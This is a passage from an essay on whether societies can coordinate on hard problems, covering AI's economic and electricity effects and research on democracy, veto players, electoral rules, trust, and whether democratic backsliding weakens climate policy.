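Amodei's later essays rely more on government. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated a prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and called for progressive taxation. He also complained that AI was so profitable that even simple restraints on it were hard to pass. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he worried that the economy might get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", in which sharing the gains would be harder than producing them. His proposals include wage insurance, taxes on relevant companies and, if demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support. Legislatures would have to pass nearly all of these proposals, and he thinks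 legislatures are much too slow for AI. Because Amodei has an obvious interest in promoting AI, his doubts about it are more persuasive than his hopes.

### Knowledge and consent

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reply in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the barriers to climate action are economic structures, misinformation and companies that profit from the present arrangement, rather than a lack of technology or knowledge. Renewables, they argue, are already cheaper than fossil fuels.

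This is mostly right about electricity, but too sweeping for the rest of the economy. Steel, cement and long-distance flights still lack clean alternatives that are cheap and widely available. In 2023 the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that about 35% of the cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would have to come from technologies not yet on the market. AI research could help a great deal in developing them.

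O'Neill and colleagues also expect people to use more of whatever AI makes more efficient, until the growth in use exceeds the savings. A factory that halves its energy use per tonne would have to more than double its output to use more energy than before. That is possible over several decades of fast growth, but it is a lot to assume for every product. Their remedies include caps on resource use and national or international control of AI development. These would require much more agreement than a climate treaty does.

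AI has shown that it can solve very hard intellectual problems. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier but now wrote most of the software at the leading AI companies, and that it had made similar gains in mathematics. But proving a theorem doesn't require anyone's consent. Other mathematicians can check the proof step by step, and those who expected the opposite result don't have to give up any income if the proof is correct.

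Some mathematics is directly useful in public decisions. Linear programming, for example, finds the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements, and grid operators use it to decide which power plants to run. But someone has to choose what to minimise and whose costs to count. The two towns that each wanted the bridge on their own side would get 8 in total at either site, so a better algorithm would not settle their disagreement.

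Still, knowledge can shrink a conflict. The dam in the earlier example flooded a field worth 20 to one household. If an engineer found a way to flood only a corner worth 2, the neighbours could easily compensate the owner. DuPont's substitutes similarly reduced the conflict over CFCs. But a better container for the nuclear waste proposed for Yucca Mountain might satisfy only some Nevadans, and not those who simply think the waste belongs in another state.

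### Who gets the gains?

Growth from AI could pay for generous policies against poverty. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) discusses the most extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which AI makes the American economy 32.4% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be, while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45.2%. Total labour income hardly changes in this scenario, because the economy's extra growth offsets the fall in labour's share.

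For every $100 of income without AI, labour would get $60 and owners of capital $40. With AI, labour would still get about $60, but owners would get almost $73. Nearly all of the gain would go to owners. Workers as a group would be no poorer, though those who lost their jobs might be much poorer. Restoring labour's 60% share would require taxing owners about $20, or 27% of their income, and transferring it to workers. Owners would still be far better off than without AI, but they would have a strong incentive to lobby against the tax.

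Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that societies already know how to support people who don't work, because they already support children, pensioners and carers, and that productive technology makes this easier. An editor's note adds that whether they will do it "is another matter entirely". The United States stopped paying the larger child tax credit in December 2021, although it had the money and the means to continue.

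### Electricity and jobs

AI also harms the environment, and academic research may understate the harm. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies. Of those about the environment, 82% were positive, but most looked at a single use, such as a smarter power grid. Only 11% considered wider effects, such as people consuming more, and barely half of those were positive.

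Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. In April 2025 the IEA expected this to reach about 945 by 2030, which may well be too low. The IEA also estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, several times what data centres would emit. But it warned that nothing was yet driving adoption on that scale.

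The costs are heavier in some places. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 American states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to make sure it will have enough power plants. For the auction covering the year from June 2025, its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to existing and expected data centres. That is about $140 for each person in the region, though businesses pay part of it. People with higher bills have a direct reason to object to data centres, though Amodei sees the hostility largely as an outlet for wider economic fears. He says AI companies should cover the increases, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. Its pledge doesn't bind its competitors, so households elsewhere would still depend on regulators.

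The evidence on jobs is less settled. Of the employment studies that Carmeno and colleagues reviewed, 48% expected AI to do harm, but more than half of all the research on well-being used no data. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment among more experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. Amodei, whose forecast concerned the next few years, said in January 2026 that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

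AI is also creating jobs. According to Amodei, data centres already account for a substantial part of American economic growth. Workers are needed to build and wire them, but many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and few office workers who lose their jobs to AI are likely to be trained electricians.

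## Which democracies act together effectively?

Even with cheaper technology, governments still have a lot to decide, and some decide much better than others. Critics of democracy say it is too slow and shortsighted to make these decisions well, and some point to China's success against poverty. Climate policy allows a fairer comparison between democracies and dictatorships, because researchers can estimate emissions from fuel use even where a government publishes few statistics.

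### Democracies and autocracies

*The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (Povitkina, 2018) compared 144 countries between 1970 and 2011, allowing for income, exports, oil production and other differences. Countries that scored one point higher on a ten-point scale of democracy emitted about 11% less carbon dioxide per person. But when a single country became one point more democratic, its emissions fell by only about 2%, and that estimate was statistically weak. The smaller figure is a better guide to what democratisation would do, because it compares each country with its own past.

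The benefit also depended on corruption. Povitkina's estimate for the comparison between countries comes to

change in log emissions per point of democracy = 0.101 − 0.028 × absence of corruption

where absence of corruption runs from 0 to 10. At 10, an extra point of democracy goes with emissions about 16% lower. At 6, roughly Slovakia's score, the figure is between 6 and 7%. Below that, democracies did no better than autocracies, and about two thirds of the sample fell below it.

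A parliament can pass a good law that isn't enforced because inspectors take bribes. Brazilian law protected forests, but loggers paid local officials to let them clear the land. Povitkina contrasts this with Germany, which cut its emissions by 27% between 1990 and 2015, although part of that fall came from the collapse of East German industry after reunification. Honest administration didn't help much without democracy, since the less corrupt autocracies emitted about as much as the others after Povitkina controlled for income and other factors.

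Democracies may also look cleaner because they import goods whose production pollutes other countries. Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger (2025), in *Shifting environmental pollution abroad contributes to lower emissions in democracies*, studied 161 countries from 1990 to 2015 and found that democracies moved more of their emissions abroad. Among the more democratic countries, high offshoring was associated with domestic emissions about 1.75 tonnes per person lower than with low offshoring. Among the less democratic, the gap was about 0.75 tonnes. Moving production from one country to another does not in itself reduce global emissions.

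Still, some of the advantage is probably real. In *Exporting pollution*, Ben-David, Kleimeier and Viehs found that multinationals based in countries with strict environmental rules did more of their polluting abroad but emitted less in total. Democracy also seems to partly protect the countries where polluting factories end up. In *Can democracy protect lower income countries from becoming pollution havens*, Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025) estimated that democracy in countries outside the OECD offset about 0.14 tonnes per person of the emissions that came with trade and foreign investment.

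In *Democracy and the Environment* (2026), Baragwanath and Gulzar reviewed this research and found at best a weak positive correlation between democracy and environmental results. They think "democracy" is too coarse a category to explain much. Its parts do seem to differ. *The diverse impacts of democracy on greenhouse gas emissions* (2025), which covers more than 150 countries, links lower emissions more strongly to popular voting and active civil society than to judicial limits on the executive.

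Shen (2024), in *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?*, accepts that a dictator who cares about the climate can act quickly, but argues that such a government may then struggle to find out whether people are obeying. In a democracy, residents and journalists complain about local factories, which costs the government nothing. Where people are afraid to complain, the government has to send inspectors.

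In China, the first wave of one inspection campaign penalised 29,000 businesses and held more than 18,000 officials accountable. Fines totalled about $224 million, or under $8,000 per business, so the threat to officials' careers probably had more effect than the fines. Shen reports that repeated campaigns of this kind have kept pollution violations down. But contractors who were supposed to check companies' carbon data have knowingly helped to falsify it, and China's leaders gave the environment serious attention only after 2012. Shen doesn't estimate how much any of this affects emissions, and most of the evidence comes from one country.

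### Veto players

Democracies with fewer veto players should get more done, because each veto player can stop a proposal. The political scientist George Tsebelis (2002) argued that the distance between veto players' policy preferences matters as well as their number.

Suppose a country taxes carbon at €20 a tonne, and each veto player accepts any change that brings the tax closer to the rate it wants. A party that wants €60 would accept any rate from €20 to €100. Its coalition partner wants €30 and would accept any rate up to €40, so they could settle on €35. Adding an upper house that wants €50 would not prevent this, because it would accept €35 too, but an upper house that wants €15 would block any increase.

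Once the tax is €35, vetoes protect it. If a party that wants no carbon tax replaces the coalition partner, the new party can't cut the tax without the consent of the party that wants €60.

The evidence fits this two-sided picture fairly well. *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, cites a study by Madden (2014) which found that rich countries with more veto points adopted fewer climate policies. The review also describes how Germany's upper house blocked cuts to solar subsidies in 2012 because states with renewable energy jobs opposed them. The European Union needs many governments to agree before it can do almost anything, and 81% of the climate measures it has adopted since 1992 remain in force. However, *Democracy, Autocracy, and Everything in Between* (2022) found only limited evidence that political constraints stop environmental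 policy from changing in either direction.

Formal veto powers also obstruct legislation less when one party holds them. The United States passed its large climate subsidies when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and cut many of them when Republicans held all three.

### Proportional elections and organised bargaining

Finnegan (2019), in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, a working paper published in revised form in 2022, asks how governments can adopt policies that cost people money now and bring benefits decades later without being punished by voters. One answer is proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote. A governing party that falls from 40% to 37% of the vote loses about 3% of all seats. If seats instead go to the candidate with the most votes in each district, a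 party can lose every seat it held by less than six points when three points of the vote swing to its main rival. Coalitions, which are common under proportional systems, also make it harder for angry voters to know whom to blame.

The other answer is concertation, meaning regular bargaining between the government and national associations of employers and workers before a bill reaches parliament. Industry gets exemptions or subsidies in return for not campaigning against the policy, which lets the government put more of the cost on households. Sweden, for example, charged households a higher rate of carbon tax than industry until 2018.

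Finnegan tested this on 18 rich democracies between 1995 and 2009, measuring climate policy by how far taxes, subsidies and regulations pushed the price of carbon-based energy above the world market price. The average gap ranged from $655 per tonne of oil equivalent in Denmark to $13 in France, and was negative in Australia, Canada and the United States. Countries that scored one point higher on a three-level scale of concertation (0 to 2) had gaps about $140 wider. When a country's own score rose by a point, its gap widened by about $46. An index of veto points had no clear effect.

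Concertation changed in only nine of the countries, and electoral rules hardly changed anywhere. The evidence for proportional representation therefore comes from comparing 18 countries with each other, and countries such as Denmark and the United States differ in many ways besides their electoral rules. The measure also misses some important things. For example, France scores close to zero even though nuclear plants, which emit very little, produce most of its electricity.

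Households paid for most of the stricter policy. Danish consumers paid about $1,000 more per tonne of oil equivalent than Danish producers did, and concertation had no clear effect on producers' costs. This pattern fits Olson's argument, since employers and unions had organisations taking part in the negotiations, while energy consumers as such did not.

The oil shocks of the 1970s provide better evidence of causation, because a sudden jump in the world price put every government under similar pressure. In a 2025 study that Campos and colleagues describe, Finnegan and others found that countries with proportional elections and strong welfare states kept their high fuel taxes, while countries with winner-takes-all elections let theirs fall by 20 to 40% in real terms over the following decade. A tax set at a fixed sum per litre shrinks with inflation, so a nervous government could cut it by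 not raising it. But proportional systems kept their taxes high only where unions supported climate policy or stayed neutral.

A related study, *Changing prices in a changing climate* (Finnegan, 2022), found lower petrol taxes where elections were closer. By contrast, *Why do governments tax or subsidize fossil fuels* (Mahdavi, Martinez-Alvarez and Ross) found that fuel taxes worldwide mostly follow a country's income and fossil-fuel wealth, and that reforms follow no obvious political pattern. Both can be right if electoral rules matter mainly among rich democracies, which have similar incomes.

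Bargaining can also protect polluters. In Norway, oil workers' unions have helped to block limits on drilling, and in Poland, miners negotiated closure dates as late as 2049. Campos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Klagges in which countries with more organised bargaining had weaker carbon pricing. This seems to contradict Finnegan, but the results may differ partly because Finnegan's price gap includes every tax and subsidy on carbon-based energy, not just explicit carbon prices.

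Germany kept paying about €7 billion a year for renewable energy, while Britain reversed its subsidies when they cost roughly £1 billion, after critical press coverage and a revolt within the governing party. But Britain gave up coal faster, partly because its coal industry had no role in policymaking that would have let it object.

### Trust

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to persuade millions of strangers to stay at home, and later to get vaccinated. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted infection rates for factors such as altitude, season and national income, then tested 28 features of health systems, politics and society one at a time.

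Countries where more people said that most people can be trusted had fewer infections, and so did countries where more people trusted the government. If trust was the cause, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%. Countries with more trust also had higher vaccination rates. Expert scores of how well countries had prepared for a pandemic did not predict infections, and neither did electoral democracy or the effectiveness of the government.

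Conditional cooperation would explain this, since people have more reason to isolate when ill if they expect their neighbours to do the same. But low trust usually comes with corruption and inequality, and testing one feature at a time cannot separate their effects. Trust also had no clear link to the share of infected people who died. Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design the study to establish causes.

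The result on preparedness is less certain than it looks, because countries that prepare well also tend to count their deaths well, which makes them look worse. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, concluded that the apparent failure of well-prepared countries was largely due to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks. After correcting for missing deaths and age, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that a score ten points higher on a preparedness index was associated with a death rate about 10% lower after 300 days, though the true difference could be close to zero. Bollyky and colleagues had also corrected for under-reporting, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

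Trust may matter more at some times than at others. *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that states whose residents had more trust in institutions had fewer excess deaths in the first year but larger increases in the next two. This may be because these states had protected more frail people early on, some of whom died later. The comparison covers only 16 states, so it is weak evidence.

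Trust also affects whether people who accept climate science support a carbon tax. Campos and colleagues cite research finding that 78% of Europeans accept that humans are changing the climate, but only 33% support taxing fossil fuels. In high-trust countries, people who accepted human-caused climate change were much more willing to support a carbon tax than those who did not. In low-trust countries, accepting it made practically no difference, so an information campaign there may convince people of the science without increasing support for the tax.

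### Ethnic and social division

Trust among strangers may be harder to build where people see themselves as members of rival groups. Researchers often measure ethnic division as

fragmentation = 1 − the sum of each group's squared share of the population

which is the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different groups. A city split 90 to 10 scores 0.18, and a city of four equal groups scores 0.75. Alberto Alesina, Reza Baqir and William Easterly (1999) found that more fragmented American cities and counties devoted a smaller share of their spending to schools, roads, sewers and rubbish collection. They suggested that groups want different things from the government, and that some people value a service less when other groups use it too.

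Diverse cities differ from homogeneous ones in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't prove that diversity itself reduces cooperation. In experiments in Kampala, Uganda, James Habyarimana and colleagues (2007) found that people who gave anonymously were no more generous to their own ethnic group than to others, but some favored their own group when other participants could see who they were. Fear of disapproval within the group seemed to matter more than dislike of outsiders, which fits Ostrom's emphasis on people being able to watch one another.

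National policy may also affect whether ethnic divisions weaken cooperation. Edward Miguel (2004) compared a district in western Kenya with a similar one in neighbouring Tanzania. Ethnically mixed areas raised less money for schools in the Kenyan district, but not in the Tanzanian one. Tanzania's government had spent decades promoting Swahili and a shared national identity. The comparison covers only two districts, but it suggests that diversity does not always weaken cooperation.

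### Independent expert bodies

Governments let central banks set interest rates because politicians are tempted to cut them before elections. Some people hope expert bodies can protect climate policy from similar pressure. Britain's Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created in 2008, advises on legally binding limits for emissions over five-year periods. Unlike a central bank, the committee cannot set policy itself. Its long-term advice will also take decades to judge, whereas the effect of interest rates on inflation can be seen within a couple of years.

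The best numbers concern climate ministries, which are not independent. Limberg, Steinebach and Nyrup (2024) followed 169 countries, some of which set up such ministries at different times between 2000 and 2021. Campos and colleagues report that a ministry cut emissions by a cumulative 1.06 tonnes per person over five years, but only in countries with strong administrations. The staggered timing helps separate cause from correlation, but it can't entirely rule out that governments create a ministry just when they have decided to cut emissions anyway.

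Climate laws appear to have smaller effects, reducing emissions by about 0.8% at first and 1.8% in the long run. Ireland and Finland modelled laws on Britain's, but these did not work as the British law had because monitoring and enforcement differed. Expert bodies also need the public's trust. Across 23 European countries, people who worried about the climate were more likely to support climate policies if they trusted courts and other impartial institutions, while trust in politicians made less difference.

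### Crises

An emergency makes it harder for a democracy to defend inaction, but it doesn't determine what the government will do. France answered the 1973 oil shock with a huge nuclear power programme, while the United States held down the price of oil, which encouraged people to keep using it. In *Why nations lead or lag in energy transitions*, Meckling, Lipscy and colleagues describe how some governments gave priority to clean energy after Russia invaded Ukraine, while others gave priority to producing more fossil fuels. They argue that governments can change course when institutions either shield them from opponents or help them compensate those who lose out.

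Leaders of democracies have good reason to want quick relief in an energy crisis. *The Political Costs of Oil Price Shocks*, a study of elections around the world, shows that a jump in the price of imported oil reduces a leader's chance of re-election in democracies but not in autocracies. A president who faces voters next year therefore has more reason to subsidise petrol than to build a railway that opens in ten years.

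Policies adopted in a crisis can also end with it. The United States increased its child tax credit in response to the pandemic, but the increase lasted less than a year.

### What a government can change in a few years

A government that wants to improve coordination before the next election can pass a law to set up a climate ministry or an advisory council within months, whereas waiting for the population to become more trusting would take too long. But the evidence suggests that such bodies achieve little where the administration is weak.

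Electoral reform takes longer and needs the consent of politicians who won under the old rules. New Zealand held its first referendum on reform in 1992 and its first proportional election in 1996, but few established democracies have followed. Some veto rules are easier to change. In 2013 a single US Senate vote ended the minority's power to block most presidential nominees, and Republicans benefited from the change once they had a majority.

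Organised bargaining can begin and end quickly. Ireland's government began negotiating national agreements with unions and employers in 1987, and the arrangement collapsed during the financial crisis about twenty years later. Corruption usually takes much longer to reduce, although Georgia made quick progress against petty bribery after 2003, partly by dismissing its entire traffic police. Given Povitkina's results, an honest inspectorate may help a corrupt democracy more than a better electoral system would.

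Trust in government can improve within one emergency if people see that officials are competent and honest. During the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, according to Bollyky and colleagues, the response relied on daily household checks by youth leaders, pastors and imams whom people already knew. Trust between strangers probably changes much more slowly. No government can change its country's ethnic make-up much in a few years, and none should want to.

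Compensation is among the quickest things to change, and it has some of the better evidence behind it. Spain negotiated an agreement to support coal-mining areas as their mines closed. A study that Campos and colleagues cite compared the affected towns with similar towns elsewhere and found that the governing party's vote share rose 1.8 percentage points more in the mining towns. The drawback is that once a government has paid one group generously to accept a change, other industries have a reason to hold out for more.

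## Is this capacity declining, and does the decline harm policy?

No index measures how well a society manages all five steps, from noticing a problem to correcting a decision. People who think the capacity is declining usually point to something related, such as the state of democracy, trust in government, hostility between political camps, or how little legislation parliaments pass. These have not all moved in the same direction.

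### What V-Dem measures

The most quoted figures on democracy come from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic. They find that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. For the first time in over 50 years, they class the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, which means that its elections are free and fair but its courts and legislature restrain the government less than a liberal democracy requires.

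V-Dem asks experts on each country to answer questions such as whether an election was free and fair, mostly on scales of 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. A statistical model combines their answers and adjusts for some experts being harsher than others. The results go into an electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, voting rights and the freedoms of speech and association. A liberal democracy index adds the rule of law and checks on the executive.

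A country counts as autocratizing once yearly falls of more than 0.01 on the electoral index add up to more than 0.1. If a country starts at 0.80 and loses 0.03 a year, V-Dem will identify it in the fourth year, when it reaches 0.68, and then date the decline back to the first. The count of autocratizing countries for 2025 may therefore rise later, so it is too early to tell whether the drop from a record 50 in 2021 means that the worst is over. Some countries also left the list for bad reasons, such as Russia, whose decline ended because it had become a stable autocracy.

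The global decline is larger when countries are weighted by population. The average country's score on the liberal index has fallen by 10% since 2012, to about its 1995 level. Weighted by population, the average has fallen by 30% since 2003, to its 1978 level. Population-based figures depend heavily on India, which has nearly 1.5 billion people. If V-Dem classed India as a democracy rather than an autocracy, the share of humanity living in autocracies would be about 56%.

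Recovery is possible too. Brazil, Poland, Botswana and Guatemala all reversed a decline before it led to democratic breakdown, in each case after an election removed the people in power.

Several of the most common declines affect particular steps of collective action. In the ten years to 2025, governments in 44 countries increased media censorship, which makes problems harder to notice. Political leaders in 37 countries consulted a narrower range of people, and legislatures in 31 became less able to investigate the executive, which makes mistakes harder to correct. But a president who ignores the legislature may decide faster, so a country whose democracy score falls hasn't necessarily lost the ability to act.

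### Are the experts too gloomy?

*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) found hardly any sign of a global decline in democracy in data up to about 2021, using measures that require little judgement. Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. Governments were jailing more journalists, but fewer were being killed.

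Little and Meng suspect that the experts have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's model can correct for one expert who always gives a 2 where another gives a 3. But if years of alarming news lead both to mark every country half a point lower, the change will show up as a real decline, because the model holds each expert's standards constant over time. Little and Meng accept that democracy has declined in some countries, including Hungary and Venezuela, and that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that their own indicators miss.

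In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, a V-Dem working paper, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion on 334 of the project's experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. A random half of the experts answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 to 1, this group rated their own country's trend at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This group also rated the trend in local restaurant quality lower, at 0.63 compared with 0.71, and that difference was statistically significant.

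Thinking about the world's troubles made experts gloomier about restaurants but had no clear effect on their ratings of democracy. This is moderately reassuring, but changing the order of two questions is a very mild treatment compared with ten years of headlines, and the margin of error allows for an effect on democracy ratings as large as 0.11. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports that academics who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about American democracy than other academics in the same surveys, but both groups read the same news, which could have biased them in the same way.

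The Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which also relies heavily on experts, gives less alarming results. Almost three quarters of the 167 countries it scored improved or held steady in 2025, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Democracy stabilizes globally after eight years of decline, EIU says*. The index's score for the United States fell, as V-Dem's did.

As a third approach, Democratic Erosion (2025), a research project, recommends recording specific events, such as a leader's attack on the courts or a protest defending them. Researchers have less room to disagree about whether such an event happened, but they hear about more of these events in countries with an active press.

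The case for serious decline in particular countries is much stronger than for a large decline everywhere. The US score on V-Dem's liberal index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. A drop of that size took Hungary about four years under Viktor Orbán. Little and Meng's data end too early to test for the US decline.

### Trust, polarization and new laws

Trust in government has been fairly stable in rich democracies. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that in the 18 countries with figures for all three surveys, the share of people with high or moderately high trust in their national government was 43.2% in 2021, 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in 2025. Across all 33 member countries in the latest survey, 40% had that much trust and 43% had little or none. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) notes that people trust the police, courts and civil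 service considerably more than the national government.

Between 2023 and 2025, trust rose in Iceland, Norway, South Korea, Portugal and Britain, barely changed in Germany, Italy and Switzerland, and fell in France, Belgium, Greece, Chile and Slovakia. These trends match V-Dem's list poorly. Britain and Italy are both new on the list, but trust didn't fall in either country.

Three surveys over four years can't rule out a longer decline. In Greece, an average of 44% of people tended to trust the government before 2008. That share fell to 7% in 2012, during the debt crisis, and had not returned to its earlier average by 2023. The United States did not take part in the OECD survey, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27% of Americans who were asked the same question trusted the federal government, slightly fewer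 than a year earlier.

Affective polarization, meaning dislike and distrust of the other political side, has not risen everywhere either. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) tracked twelve OECD countries over four decades. Polarization rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries and fell in six.

However, *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* cites a study of twenty Western democracies by Gidron and others, which found that people had come to dislike opposing parties more and like their own less. Both findings can be right, because researchers usually measure polarization as the gap between the two feelings. If voters used to rate their own party 80 out of 100 and its rival 40, and now rate them 70 and 30, the gap is still 40, but the rival's supporters would find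 these voters harder to work with.

Much of the research on the effects of polarization comes from the United States. A survey experiment in nine democracies led one of its researchers to warn that treating America as the standard case can mislead (University of Bergen, *Is political polarization dangerous?*).

Counts of new laws are hard to compare between countries, since one parliament may put into a single act what another spreads over ten. In the United States, Nord and colleagues count 49 laws that Congress passed in 2025, nearly all on minor matters, against 225 executive orders that Trump signed. But Congress had passed only about 34 laws in 2023, when the parties shared control, and one of the 2025 laws cut taxes, health coverage for the poor and climate subsidies. Congress could still make very large decisions when one party controlled it, but it had become much less willing to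 question the president's decisions.

### Does backsliding weaken climate policy?

Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025), in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, studied 160 countries between 1991 and 2022 and found no systematic evidence that countries do less about the climate when they become less democratic. Democracies do, however, have somewhat lower emissions on average than similar autocracies.

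They used V-Dem's electoral index and counted a country as backsliding when its score fell by at least 0.1 and the fall was too large to be measurement error. They then looked at greenhouse gas emissions per person and at how many climate policies a country adopted each year, taken from a database of more than 6,000 policies.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe what a backsliding country would have done if its democracy had stayed intact. Bernauer and Böhmelt estimated this in three ways, all of which learn from countries and years without backsliding:

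- The fixed effects method starts from a country's usual level and adds whatever was happening worldwide that year. If a country normally adopts one policy fewer than average and the average this year is four, the method predicts three. Should the country adopt two, the estimated effect of backsliding is −1.
- The interactive fixed effects method also lets a worldwide shock affect countries differently, as a jump in the oil price would affect Norway and Japan.
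- Matrix completion treats the data as a table of countries and years, blanks out the cells where backsliding occurred and fills them in from patterns in the rest of the table.

All three methods also adjusted for income, population, ties to the rest of the world and the previous year's result.

The estimated effects of backsliding on policy were tiny and, if anything, positive. For a country that would otherwise have adopted four policies in a year, the fixed effects estimate implies about 4.1 under backsliding, with a 95% range of roughly 3.7 to 4.6. Estimated emissions were 0.2% to 0.6% higher, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar with stricter definitions of backsliding and when looking only at right-wing governments. In one alternative model, emissions rose by 0.8%, but this was only weakly significant.

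The result for policies is more reliable than the one for emissions. Each of the three emissions models failed at least one of Bernauer and Böhmelt's checks on their methods. One model, for example, showed an "effect" in the two years before backsliding began.

### What the study could have missed

The database records only adoptions, so a government that passes two minor climate measures and abolishes a major one scores two. Bernauer and Böhmelt point out that it also misses governments that leave a law in place but stop funding or enforcing it. Hungary, for instance, wrote a target of net zero emissions by 2050 into law in 2020, ten years into Orbán's rule, and that law counts as a new policy whatever the government does later.

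When Bernauer and Böhmelt looked only at policies that national experts considered high-impact, the estimate was negative but too imprecise to rule out either a large fall or a large rise. It therefore remains possible that backsliding governments keep adopting easy policies and avoid hard ones, which is the most worrying possibility.

Emissions change slowly because power plants and cars last for decades. The fixed effects model predicts each year's emissions mostly from the previous year's. If backsliding added 1% to emissions every year, which is within that model's margin of error, emissions would be about 6% higher after ten years. The figures also leave out deforestation, so they largely miss the sharp rise in Amazon clearing in Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro.

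The data end in 2022, before the American decline and the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. An average over many countries would also hide a few severe cases. But the study covers three decades and many episodes of backsliding, and it rules out a large average drop in the number of new policies. That these countries kept adopting climate policies is evidence against the claim that backsliding generally brings climate policy to a halt.

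### Studies that find harm

Bernauer and Böhmelt mention two earlier studies that suggest backsliding harms the environment, Tosun and Schaub (2024) on autocratization and Böhmelt (2021) on populism. But a government can be populist without rigging elections, and vice versa, so populism could harm the environment even if backsliding on average does not.

The evidence of harm is better in health. Simon Wigley and colleagues (2020) studied 17 low- and middle-income countries that began autocratizing between 2000 and 2010. They compared each with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before autocratization began. After ten years, an index of how well health services reached the people who needed them had risen from 42.5 to 47.6 out of 100. Wigley and colleagues estimate that it would have reached 51.1 without autocratization. Life expectancy also rose more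 slowly than in the synthetic controls.

Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch (2023) used a similar method on populist leaders since 1900 and found that income per person was about 10% lower after 15 years than it would otherwise have been.

Both studies measure how people fared over a decade or more, while Bernauer and Böhmelt mostly measure what governments adopted in a given year. Harm from neglected clinics or frightened investors would show up in data on outcomes but could easily be absent from data on policies. However, if an economic crisis both brings an autocrat to power and empties the health budget, the synthetic control method may attribute the crisis's effects to the autocrat.

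### Old policies and new problems

Health coverage in Wigley's 17 countries continued to improve, but more slowly, possibly because existing policies largely continue without new agreement. Pensions go out every month under laws parliaments passed decades ago, and the people who receive them will fight any cut. A society might lose much of its ability to agree on anything new and show little sign of it for years.

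Old policies do wear out if nobody updates them. The US federal minimum wage last rose in 2009, to $7.25 an hour, and by 2025 inflation had removed about a third of its value. (Many states have set higher minimums of their own.)

Whether existing policies survive depends on how the capacity to coordinate has declined. Gridlock blocks new laws but also protects existing ones, because a divided legislature can't repeal them. When power moves to a single leader, existing policies lose that protection, although the government may respond very quickly to a new problem if the leader cares about it.

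| | Existing policy | A new problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gridlock | Survives but goes out of date | Slow response or none |
| Power concentrated in one leader | Easy to repeal | Fast response if the leader wants one, with less chance of correcting mistakes |

V-Dem's indexes mainly detect the second condition, but people who complain that nothing gets done are usually describing the first. The United States has had some of both conditions.

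Bernauer and Böhmelt found no drop in new decisions in backsliding countries, which counts somewhat against the idea that these countries merely rely on old ones. But climate change was a familiar problem for most of the period, which made it easier to respond to than an unfamiliar one. Governments could copy one another's laws, and members of the European Union had to adopt many of its rules.

Surveys offer a little evidence on whether this capacity is declining. In OECD countries, 51% of people expect public institutions to be ready to protect lives in a large emergency, and 42% expect the government to regulate new technologies appropriately. Both figures have hardly changed since 2023. The share who are confident that their country will cut emissions has fallen by three or four points, to 38%. OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* also reports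 that 39% think a policy would change if most people opposed it, and that such assessments have become more positive. These are only opinions, and most people have little way of knowing how ready their government is.

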